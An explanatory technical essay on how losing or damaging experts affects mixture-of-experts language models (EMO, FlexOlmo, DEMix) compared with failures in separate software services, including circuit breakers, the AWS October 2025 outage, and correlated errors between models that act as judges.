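| All experts except the eighth with the largest neuron weights | 62.38 | 61.49 | 58.60 |
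| All experts | 62.02 | 60.73 | 56.71 |
| All experts, attention and the output layer | 61.05 | 58.45 | 49.74 |

At the highest noise level, adding noise to all the experts lowered the average score by 6.46 points. Adding it to attention and the output layer as well lowered the score by another 6.97 points, although those parts contain only about 5% of the parameters. In DeepSeekMoE, noise in the shared experts alone, which hold 3.26% of the parameters, did more harm than noise in all the routed experts, which hold 91.28%. The parts that process every token are therefore much more sensitive for their size. None of the eight tests requires a written answer. The results for this kind of noise are averages over all eight, so they don't show whether scores fell more in some subjects than in others.

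## Can a model be trained so that losing experts harms only one subject?

Developers can get close to this by training each expert on one kind of text. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) removed the news expert from a model built this way. The model got worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This looks like a contained fault, but the test removed only one expert and was unlikely to reveal harm to other subjects. In other designs, experts come to specialize by subject during training. The main experiments on those designs test whether the model can still handle a subject when it keeps only that subject's experts, rather than whether removing those experts harms other subjects.

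### One pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues designed EMO so that groups of experts would form around subjects without labelled training data. They relied on the words in a document usually being about the same subject. In a standard model, the router can send each token to any of the experts in a layer, so a long article can end up using nearly all of them. During EMO's training, the router selects a pool of experts for each document and sends the document's tokens only to experts in that pool.

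If pₜ(i) is the probability that the router gives expert i at token t, the pool for a document of T tokens is

D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) · Σ pₜ(i)

where the sum runs over the document's tokens. For each token, the model sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, divides the others by their sum, and picks the top k as usual.

In a layer with four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token, suppose a document has two tokens, with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4). The averages are 0.35, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25, so the pool contains experts 1 and 3. The second token would have gone to expert 4 but must now use expert 3, whose weight rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Over many documents, experts that share a pool learn to handle the same kind of text together.

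The usual load-balancing penalty makes it harder to keep each document to a few experts. Developers often calculate the penalty separately on each processor, over only a few documents, so it pushes the tokens of a single document towards many experts. Training EMO this way was unstable, so Wang and colleagues counted expert use across all the processors instead. Over a large and varied set of documents, the router can use all the experts equally while each document uses only a few, because medical articles can use one group of experts and film reviews another.

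The size of the pool also matters. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32 experts, the model scored 36.6 on MMLU when it kept 32 experts per layer for each subject, but only 33.6 with all 128. When Wang and colleagues instead drew a random pool size between 8 and 128 for each document, the scores rose to 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all 128.

### Does a subject survive on its own experts?

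Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model on the same trillion tokens. Both models have 14 billion parameters, and each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. They differ only in the training method. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts by their average router probability on sample questions, deleted all but the highest-ranked, and tested the model on that subject. The table gives the scores they report without further training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

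| Experts kept per layer | MMLU, standard | MMLU, EMO | MMLU-Pro, standard | MMLU-Pro, EMO | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, EMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

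In Wang and colleagues' summary of the MMLU and MMLU-Pro results, EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it keeps an eighth, while the standard model loses about 10 and 15. These figures understate the difference, because random guessing scores 25 points on MMLU. With 16 experts per layer, the standard model lost its whole margin over guessing, while EMO lost 2.9 points of a 17.8-point margin, or 16%.

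The standard model's failure was not specific to any subject. The version with eight experts per layer wrote "2005" over and over when given a simple arithmetic problem about how long two friends slept. EMO with the same number of experts solved that problem and answered two others incorrectly but in readable sentences.

EMO's advantage doesn't come from having interchangeable experts. When the researchers chose which experts to keep at random, both models soon did no better than guessing as the number of experts shrank. Choosing them with EASY-EP, the pruning method described earlier, helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but the model still fell to guessing when it kept few. EMO did about equally well with either selection method.

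This comes with slightly lower scores for the full EMO model on some tests. It scored 12.0 on GSM8K, compared with 13.9 for the standard model, and 57.9 against 59.7 on Gen5, a group of five tests in which the model writes its answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a gap of 1.9 points could be chance. But EMO also scored lower when both models were trained on 130 billion tokens, with 4.2 against 5.2 on GSM8K and 49.2 against 51.0 on Gen5. On MMLU, EMO did slightly better than the standard model in both comparisons.

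A standard model can acquire part of this structure late in training. Wang and colleagues trained one normally on a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only to a final 50 billion. When cut to 32 experts per layer, its MMLU score fell by 3.5 points, from 42.3 to 38.8. The standard model without this final phase lost 11.6 points, and EMO lost 1.4. With all its experts, the late-trained model scored 13.0 on GSM8K, so it also gave up less ability on that test than EMO did.

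### Why the grouping has to follow documents

To see what the experts had learned, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters with similar routing. In the standard model, typical clusters were prepositions, proper names, and forms of the verb "to be". In EMO, they included health, film and book reviews, and US politics. Medical and legal articles both use prepositions, so a model whose experts specialize in parts of speech needs most of its experts for every subject.

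This may explain why an earlier attempt did less well. *ModuleFormer* (2023) replaced the usual load-balancing penalty with one that rewards mutual information between tokens and experts. Mutual information is high when the model uses all its experts about equally but the choice of expert for each token is nearly certain. A model can achieve that by routing prepositions to one expert and names to another, without any grouping by subject.

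*ModuleFormer* reports that after further training on one task, developers can prune the unused experts without losing performance on that task. A separate penalty during that training concentrates the work in fewer experts. The model has therefore already adapted to working without the pruned experts, so the result is weak evidence of how the original model would perform if it suddenly lost them.

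Wang and colleagues point out that ModuleFormer's developers had compared it only with dense models. When Wang's team tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of the experts, which they say matches the original results.

### Keeping experts is only half the test

If a model keeps only its mathematics experts and can still do mathematics, those experts are enough for mathematics. A test of containment would remove them and check that performance drops in mathematics but not in history or law. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because its performance in history might depend on some of the same experts.

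EMO's groups certainly overlap. The researchers kept 32 experts per layer for each of 16 MMLU subjects, a total of 512 selections per layer. A layer has only 127 routed experts, so each expert was selected for about four subjects on average. Removing the 32 experts selected for mathematics would very likely remove experts that other subjects use too.

That might still do little harm. Small pools in training often forced tokens to use an expert other than their top-ranked one, so EMO may work well with substitutes. But then its performance on mathematics might also survive the loss of the mathematics experts, which would be fault masking instead of containment.

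Wang and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but they suggest that in products for children, developers could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and that they could restrict access to the model's experts that hold biomedical knowledge. Both uses require the model to lose the unwanted ability and keep the rest, a combination the paper didn't test.

The paper contains some indirect evidence in favour. Wang and colleagues compared how 24 kinds of web page use the experts. They scored each pair from 0, meaning that the two kinds have no experts in common, to 1, meaning that they use the experts in the same proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

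EMO also did worse on MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects. Its subsets of 32 and eight experts scored lower there than models of the same size trained from scratch, but matched or beat such models on specific subjects. The researchers left this category out of their averages and take the result as a sign that EMO's abilities are localised, since a mixture of subjects would need more groups of experts than a small subset can hold. The result fits with containment, but it could also occur if every group did some work for subjects other than its own.

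Wang and colleagues also took 32 experts per layer out of EMO, trained them further as a separate small model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, though it did not do as well as the small model alone. So a group of experts can change considerably and still work with the others. They call this test preliminary and don't report how the change affected other subjects. If training the mathematics experts further made the model worse at law, the groups would not be as independent as separate services are meant to be.

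### Giving each expert its own data

With labelled training data, researchers know in advance what an expert is for. If they train an expert only on court opinions, they can predict that removing it will make the model worse at legal text.

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (*DEMix Layers*, 2021) built an early model of this kind with eight experts in each layer, one for each source of text. During training, they sent each whole document to the expert matching its source label, so the model needed no learned router. At inference, they could mix the experts, weighting each by the estimated probability that the text came from its source. They then disabled one expert at a time and measured perplexity on text from that expert's source. For comparison, they retrained the model from scratch without that source.

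| Text | All experts | Its expert disabled | Retrained without this text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight sources | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Disabling an expert did nearly as much harm as never training the model on that expert's source, and for web pages and news it did more. Most of what the model had learned from each source was therefore in that source's expert.

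These figures cover only the text that belonged to the missing expert. The effect on other text depends partly on the model's design. If the model sends a medical paper only to the medical expert, no prediction in that paper can change when the legal expert is removed or returns random numbers. Few mixture-of-experts models separate their experts this strictly.

The separation hurts performance on text that doesn't fit the labels. On eight new sources, the largest version of the model had an average perplexity of 21.1 even with the best single expert for each source, compared with 17.8 for a dense model. Mixing the experts reduced perplexity to 17.0, but it also made predictions for each kind of text depend on several experts. For Reddit comments, the estimated weights were about 80% for the Reddit expert, 11% for the web expert and 8% for the news expert. Losing the web expert would therefore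 change the model's predictions for Reddit, though probably not by much.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) goes further by training the experts as separate models. It makes several copies of one language model, trains each on a different subject with no communication between them, then merges the copies and trains the merged model. According to Shi and colleagues, the copies' feed-forward networks become the merged model's experts, and their attention weights are averaged.

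The last stage of training updates the whole model on data from all the subjects. The expert that began as the mathematics copy may learn to handle other text, and other experts may learn some mathematics. The subject an expert was first trained on is therefore only a rough guide to what the model would lose without it.

### Removing the news expert from FlexOlmo

Shi and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to contribute an expert without sharing their data, and to withdraw it later, so they could not train on everyone's data after merging. When they tried the Branch-Train-MiX method with only public data in the last stage, the model scored 16.8 on two mathematics tests, compared with 50.4 for a copy trained on mathematics alone.

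One solution is to train each new expert alongside a frozen public expert. Every organisation starts with the same public model, adds a second expert to each layer, and trains only that expert and its row of the router's matrix. The attention weights also stay frozen. The new experts all learn to work with the same public expert, which helps them work with each other after they are merged. In a smaller model with four experts per layer, mathematics scores were 51.5 with this coordinated training and 19.3 without it.

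The full model has eight experts per layer: the public one and seven trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It uses four of them for each token. The researchers delete the news expert along with its rows in the routers. Training on news never altered the parts that remain, so the deletion also removes whatever the model learned from that data.

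Shi and colleagues report that removing FlexOlmo's news expert made news writing worse and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. Those tasks were general multiple-choice questions, programming and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*. This is one of the more direct tests of containment because the researchers knew from the training data which ability should suffer, and they tested unrelated ones as well.

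Its main weakness is that news writing barely depends on the news expert. The table shows scores for the public model, copies of it trained further on one kind of text, and the complete FlexOlmo model.

| Model | News writing | Mathematics | Programming | Hard reasoning (BBH) | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public model | 76.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 35.7 | 55.9 |
| Copy trained on news | 77.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 36.4 |
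| Copy trained on mathematics | 42.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Copy trained on code | 45.1 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| FlexOlmo, all experts | 80.7 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 |

The public model had no news articles in its training data, yet it scored 76.0 on news writing, only 4.7 points below FlexOlmo. Removing FlexOlmo's news expert could therefore lower that score by at most 4.7 points, unless it made the model worse than the public one. A drop that small may not be enough to show how far damage can spread.

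The mathematics expert would be a much better choice. The public model scored 40 points lower than FlexOlmo on mathematics, so removing this expert should do a lot of damage, but it might also harm other subjects. Training a copy of the public model on mathematics raised its score on hard reasoning problems from 35.7 to 45.6 and its programming score from 1.1 to 15.8. The copy trained on code scored 21.0 on programming. An expert trained on one subject can learn abilities that other subjects use, so the subject label on its training data doesn't fully determine what the model loses when the expert is removed.

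Some of FlexOlmo's abilities may depend on several experts at once. The combined model scored 60.4 on MMLU, while the best single copy, trained on educational text, scored 56.5. Shi and colleagues see such gains as a benefit of combining experts, but if an ability depends on several experts, losing any one of them could weaken it.

Training the experts separately can also lower overall performance. The version of FlexOlmo with four experts per layer averaged 47.8 across its tests. A standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data at once averaged 51.5, but used twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, the standard model averaged 46.3.

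### The parts that every subject shares

All these designs split only the feed-forward part of the model into experts. Every subject uses the same attention weights and the same embeddings, which turn each token into its starting vector. A damaged attention weight in FlexOlmo could therefore affect news, mathematics and code, however carefully the developers had separated the experts.

Gururangan and colleagues similarly conclude that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that their model has forgotten everything from that expert's text, because the shared attention and embeddings learned from every source. FlexOlmo avoids this by freezing these shared parts before private training begins, which keeps private data out of them but doesn't protect the model if they break.

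FlexOlmo's shared parts are small. The model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion when four of its eight experts run, so each expert has about 4.25 billion and the shared parts have about 3 billion, or 8% of the total. But the noise experiments on OLMoE showed that a small part that processes every token can matter as much as a far larger set of experts.

Some experts are also effectively shared across subjects. FlexOlmo's router often picks the public expert for text of every kind, probably because the other experts learned to complement it. EMO's shared expert is designed to serve every subject. In a test with a fixed pool of 32 experts, adding it raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9 to 33.6 but slightly lowered the scores of the smaller subsets. A developer who cared mainly about containment could leave it out and accept a modestly lower score for the full model.

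EMO's early layers also show little division by subject. Different kinds of web page use similar experts in those layers and different ones only in later layers, so a fault in an early expert would probably affect many subjects.

EMO's router also treats the first token of every document differently from other tokens, whatever the document is about. This is similar to Qwen3, where super experts make the whole model depend on what happens at the first token. But EMO seems less vulnerable to losing the experts used for that token. The researchers chose which experts to keep by their average use over whole prompts, in which the first token counts for very little. The small subsets therefore probably lacked many of the experts that the router usually picks for the first token, yet they still worked well.

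Developers could remove the shared parts by keeping a complete model for each subject. Branch-Train-Merge, the predecessor of Branch-Train-MiX, does this and combines only the models' final predictions, so an error in one model can't affect another's calculations. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a version that combined the two most suitable models averaged 47.6, compared with 52.4 for FlexOlmo. They attribute FlexOlmo's lead to the fact that it can choose different experts in each layer, which requires the experts to read from and write to the same residual stream.

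## How does losing an expert compare with losing a separate service?

Losing one expert usually harms a mixture-of-experts model less than losing a service with no backup harms a group of services. But if engineers know how the services depend on each other, they can tell which functions will suffer and which part is at fault more easily when a service fails than when a model loses an expert. Often they don't know the dependencies, and one service's failure can also cause others to fail.

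### Why people expect separate services to contain faults

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a particular task for a person or another program, instead of one agent that does everything. Drexler expected services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run as largely distinct systems, each calling on narrower services for parts of its task.

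The proposal borrows from software engineering, where developers divide a system by function and hide the workings of each part behind an interface. Drexler argues that this lets developers test each part by itself, reuse reliable parts and keep spares. They can also have one system check another's work, if the two are independent. His main concern is how people can control very capable AI. Separate, individually tested parts give some reason to expect faults to stay local, though he doesn't promise that every fault will.

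Drexler also cites a mixture-of-experts translation model from 2017 whose experts came to specialise without anyone assigning them tasks, and takes this as a sign that AI systems learn to divide labour. He does not say that the experts' faults would stay local. Elsewhere he warns that when developers train a system end to end, its parts may not match separate tasks, and developers may be unable to identify and test them one by one. He also argues that structured systems come from composing parts, not from dividing up a single system. Developers divide a standard mixture-of-experts model into experts but train it as a whole, so in Drexler's scheme the whole model is one service.

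*Microservices* (2014), an article defining a then-new style of software, describes an application as a set of small services. Each runs in its own process, usually manages its own database, and communicates with the others through an explicit interface. Developers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The article contrasts services with libraries, which run inside a larger program and share its memory. By this definition, an expert is closer to a library than to a service.

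The article counts failure handling as a disadvantage of separate services compared with a single program, because any call to another service can fail and developers have to write extra code to handle this. Netflix deliberately shut down services, and even whole data centres, during the working day to check that its application would survive.

### How services limit damage

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, gives an example that shows why this extra code matters. A group of servers has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests per second and normally answers each in a tenth of a second, so only 100 threads are busy.

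Now suppose that part of a database stops responding, and 5% of requests, or 50 per second, need it. If each of these requests waits 100 seconds before timing out, together they need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. The servers have only 1,000, so they can handle 19.6% of all requests. The other 80.4% fail, although only 5% needed the part of the database that stopped responding.

Engineers have several ways to prevent this. The simplest is a shorter timeout, the limit on how long a caller waits before giving up. With a timeout of one second, the stuck requests would occupy 50 threads and the healthy ones 95. All the healthy requests would then succeed.

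A circuit breaker goes further by stopping calls to a service that keeps failing. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes a breaker that counts failed calls and, once the count reaches a threshold (five in the sample code), returns an error immediately instead of making the call. After a waiting period, it lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, normal calls resume. Otherwise, the waiting period starts again. Blocking calls in this way saves the caller from waiting and reduces the load on the failing service.

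Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that recovery happens outside the breaker, for example when operators restart the failed component. The caller also needs a plan for the error. *Circuit Breaker* suggests queueing a credit card payment for later, or showing slightly old data if that is good enough.

Engineers can also give each service its own share of threads or connections. Microsoft calls this the *Bulkhead pattern*, after the partitions in a ship's hull that keep a leak in one section from flooding the rest. If Google's servers limited the stuck requests to 250 threads, the healthy requests would have 750 left. They need only 95, so they would succeed even with the 100-second timeout. The drawbacks are that some threads sit idle while others are overloaded, and the system is more complicated.

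All these protections work between services, where a caller can recognise an error or a missing reply. There is no similar protection between the experts within a layer, and the timeouts in the serving systems described earlier only detect a processor that has stopped.

### How services fail together

Services with these protections still depend on each other. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, warn that a service is "only as available as the sum of your dependencies". Suppose a service needs ten others to work, each is up 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. All ten are up together only 99.0% of the time, so their failures bring the service down for about 87 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for each of the ten.

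That calculation assumes that one failure doesn't cause another. Google calls a failure "cascading" when it grows over time because each failure makes others more likely. The most common cause is overload. In Google's example, one cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests per second. A second cluster fails, and its traffic raises the load on the first to 1,200. The first cluster's servers run out of resources and begin to crash, so it soon handles far fewer than 1,000.

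Once a service starts crashing, reducing the load to its old level may not stop the crashes. A service that starts crashing at 11,000 requests per second may keep crashing at 9,000, because only a few servers are running at any moment and each one receives the full load as soon as it restarts. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, operators may have to cut traffic to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

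Retries make overload worse. A program that gets an error often tries again, which is sensible when the problem is brief. But if a database is overloaded and three layers of software above it each make four attempts (the first try plus three retries), one user click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. Google recommends limiting retries, spacing them at random intervals, and retrying at only one level.

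Experts can't overload each other within the model's calculations. If the router sends an expert twice as many tokens, the expert's output for each token doesn't change, unless the software drops tokens above a limit. The extra tokens may still overload the processor that holds the expert and slow it down.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, shows how several of these mechanisms combine. According to the company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure began in AWS's Northern Virginia region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, failed first.

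Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. One AWS program plans which addresses to use, and a second program puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the second program so that the system can keep working if one fails.

That night, one copy was unusually slow. It checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote that plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted as obsolete. This was possible because several copies ran at once, a redundancy meant to keep the service running. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

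Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but other services took nearly 12 hours longer to recover. The table shows the main chain of events. EC2 rents out virtual servers, and Lambda runs customers' code on demand.

| Pacific time | What went wrong or recovered | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:48 PM | Programs can't connect to DynamoDB | Its addresses are gone |
| 11:48 PM to 2:24 AM | EC2's management system gradually loses its leases on physical servers, which it needs for starting new virtual ones | It uses DynamoDB to renew the leases |
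| 2:25 AM | DynamoDB's addresses are back, but EC2 still can't start new servers | So many leases need renewing that attempts time out and rejoin the queue |
| 5:28 AM | EC2 starts new servers again, but many soon lack working network connections | A backlog of network settings has built up |
| From 5:30 AM | Load balancers, which share traffic among servers, remove healthy machines | Health checks test new servers before their network settings arrive |
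| 7:04 AM | Lambda begins to run short of capacity | Failed health checks shut down its machines, and EC2 can't readily replace them |
| 9:36 AM | Healthy machines return to the load balancers | Engineers turn off the automatic removal |
| 1:50 PM | EC2 works normally | Engineers have cleared the backlogs and lifted the limits on requests |

At 2:25 AM, AWS had a problem it calls "congestive collapse", for which it had no established procedure. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management system to clear its queues. The health checks, which are meant to contain faults, later removed working capacity by reporting healthy machines as broken.

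The failure disrupted services outside AWS, including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that also spread to AWS services relying on the database.

Some boundaries held. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But at least one dependency crossed regions. Customers everywhere who used a certain kind of login for Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Virginia.

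Services can also fail silently, as experts do. AWS's Support Center switched to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass its account-information system if that system returned errors. But the system returned invalid answers instead, so the bypass never started and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Experts have an advantage over separate services in recovery. An expert stores nothing between tokens, so it builds up no leases or queues while it is missing, and it can handle the next text normally once its weights are restored. Requests can still queue if the whole model stops.

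### When AI services share a model or its mistakes

Separate AI services can share a language model, which can be a less visible dependency than a database. Suppose a company offers translation, programming help and medical information through separate interfaces, and all three services call the same model. If that model loses a super expert, all three may start producing bad text at the same time. Their timeouts and circuit breakers would not trigger as long as the replies arrived on time and in the expected format.

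Using a different model for each service removes this common cause, and one company's model can take over if another's stops. Using different models gives less protection against wrong answers, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
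| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose one service answers a question from Helm and another checks it by answering the same question separately. When both are wrong, their answers would differ, and so reveal an error, only 40% of the time, compared with 67% if their mistakes were random.

After accounting for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. On Helm, their regression also predicts about 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

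Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many models even if they have nothing in common. If the answer key is wrong, the test will mark accurate models wrong for giving the same right answer, which would also make them seem to share more errors. So the models' recorded errors overlap, but the figures overstate how much of that overlap comes from shared faults.

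The overlap still matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. Drexler's independent checks depend on using judges that don't share the errors of the models they check.

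Forecasting gives weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. Each pair of models had an error correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons.

However, the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors because their forecasts would be compared with the same outcomes. The high correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that the models share a bias.

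### Experts and services compared

The table compares an expert in a standard mixture-of-experts model with a service that has its own process and interface.

| | Expert | Separate service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the caller receives when the part fails | A vector that looks like any other, unless the serving software excludes the expert | Usually an error or no reply, but sometimes a wrong reply |
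| Who notices | Often nobody, unless a processor stops or someone tests the model | The calling program, monitoring software and often users |
| What takes over | The other experts, sometimes including a substitute that the router picks | A replica or a stored answer, if engineers have prepared one |
| Which functions suffer | Often none visibly, sometimes one kind of task, occasionally nearly all | The service's own function and those that depend on it |
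| Can engineers predict the harm from the design? | Hardly, so they have to test | They can predict much of the direct harm if they know the dependencies, but not how overload will spread |
| How operators repair or replace the part | They reload the same weights from a copy | They restart it, return to an earlier version or install a different program with the same interface |

Losing an expert compares most favorably with losing a service that has no replica. DeepSeek-V3's average score hardly changed when it lost 1/32 of its experts, even though nobody had trained the others as backups. A company that loses its only payroll service, by contrast, can't pay anyone. But if the service has a replica, the replica can give exactly the same answer as the lost service, which a substitute expert usually can't.

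The effects of losing a service are easier to predict than the effects of losing an expert. An engineer who knew that EC2 used DynamoDB to renew its leases could have predicted that EC2 would stop starting new servers while existing ones kept running. The congestive collapse was much harder to foresee, and Google accepts that engineers can rarely work out from first principles how a service will fail. An expert's design provides even less information for a prediction, since it specifies only a layer, a number and the size of some matrices. Training like EMO's can tie groups of experts to subjects, but researchers still have to discover which group serves which subject.

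Finding the cause is usually easier with services too. AWS engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records within 50 minutes, while many other services were failing. A wrong answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B has passed through hundreds of experts, none of which produces an error message. Comparing the model with an intact copy can reveal a weight that changed after training, but not a fault an expert learned during training, because every copy has it.

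However, experts are easier to test than services. Engineers often need real traffic to find out how a service fails, so Google suggests trying failures on a small part of a live system, at some risk to users. Researchers can copy a model, remove one expert, and ask the same questions before and after without affecting users. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing each expert in turn would take 6,144 tests, and removing every possible pair would take nearly 19 million.
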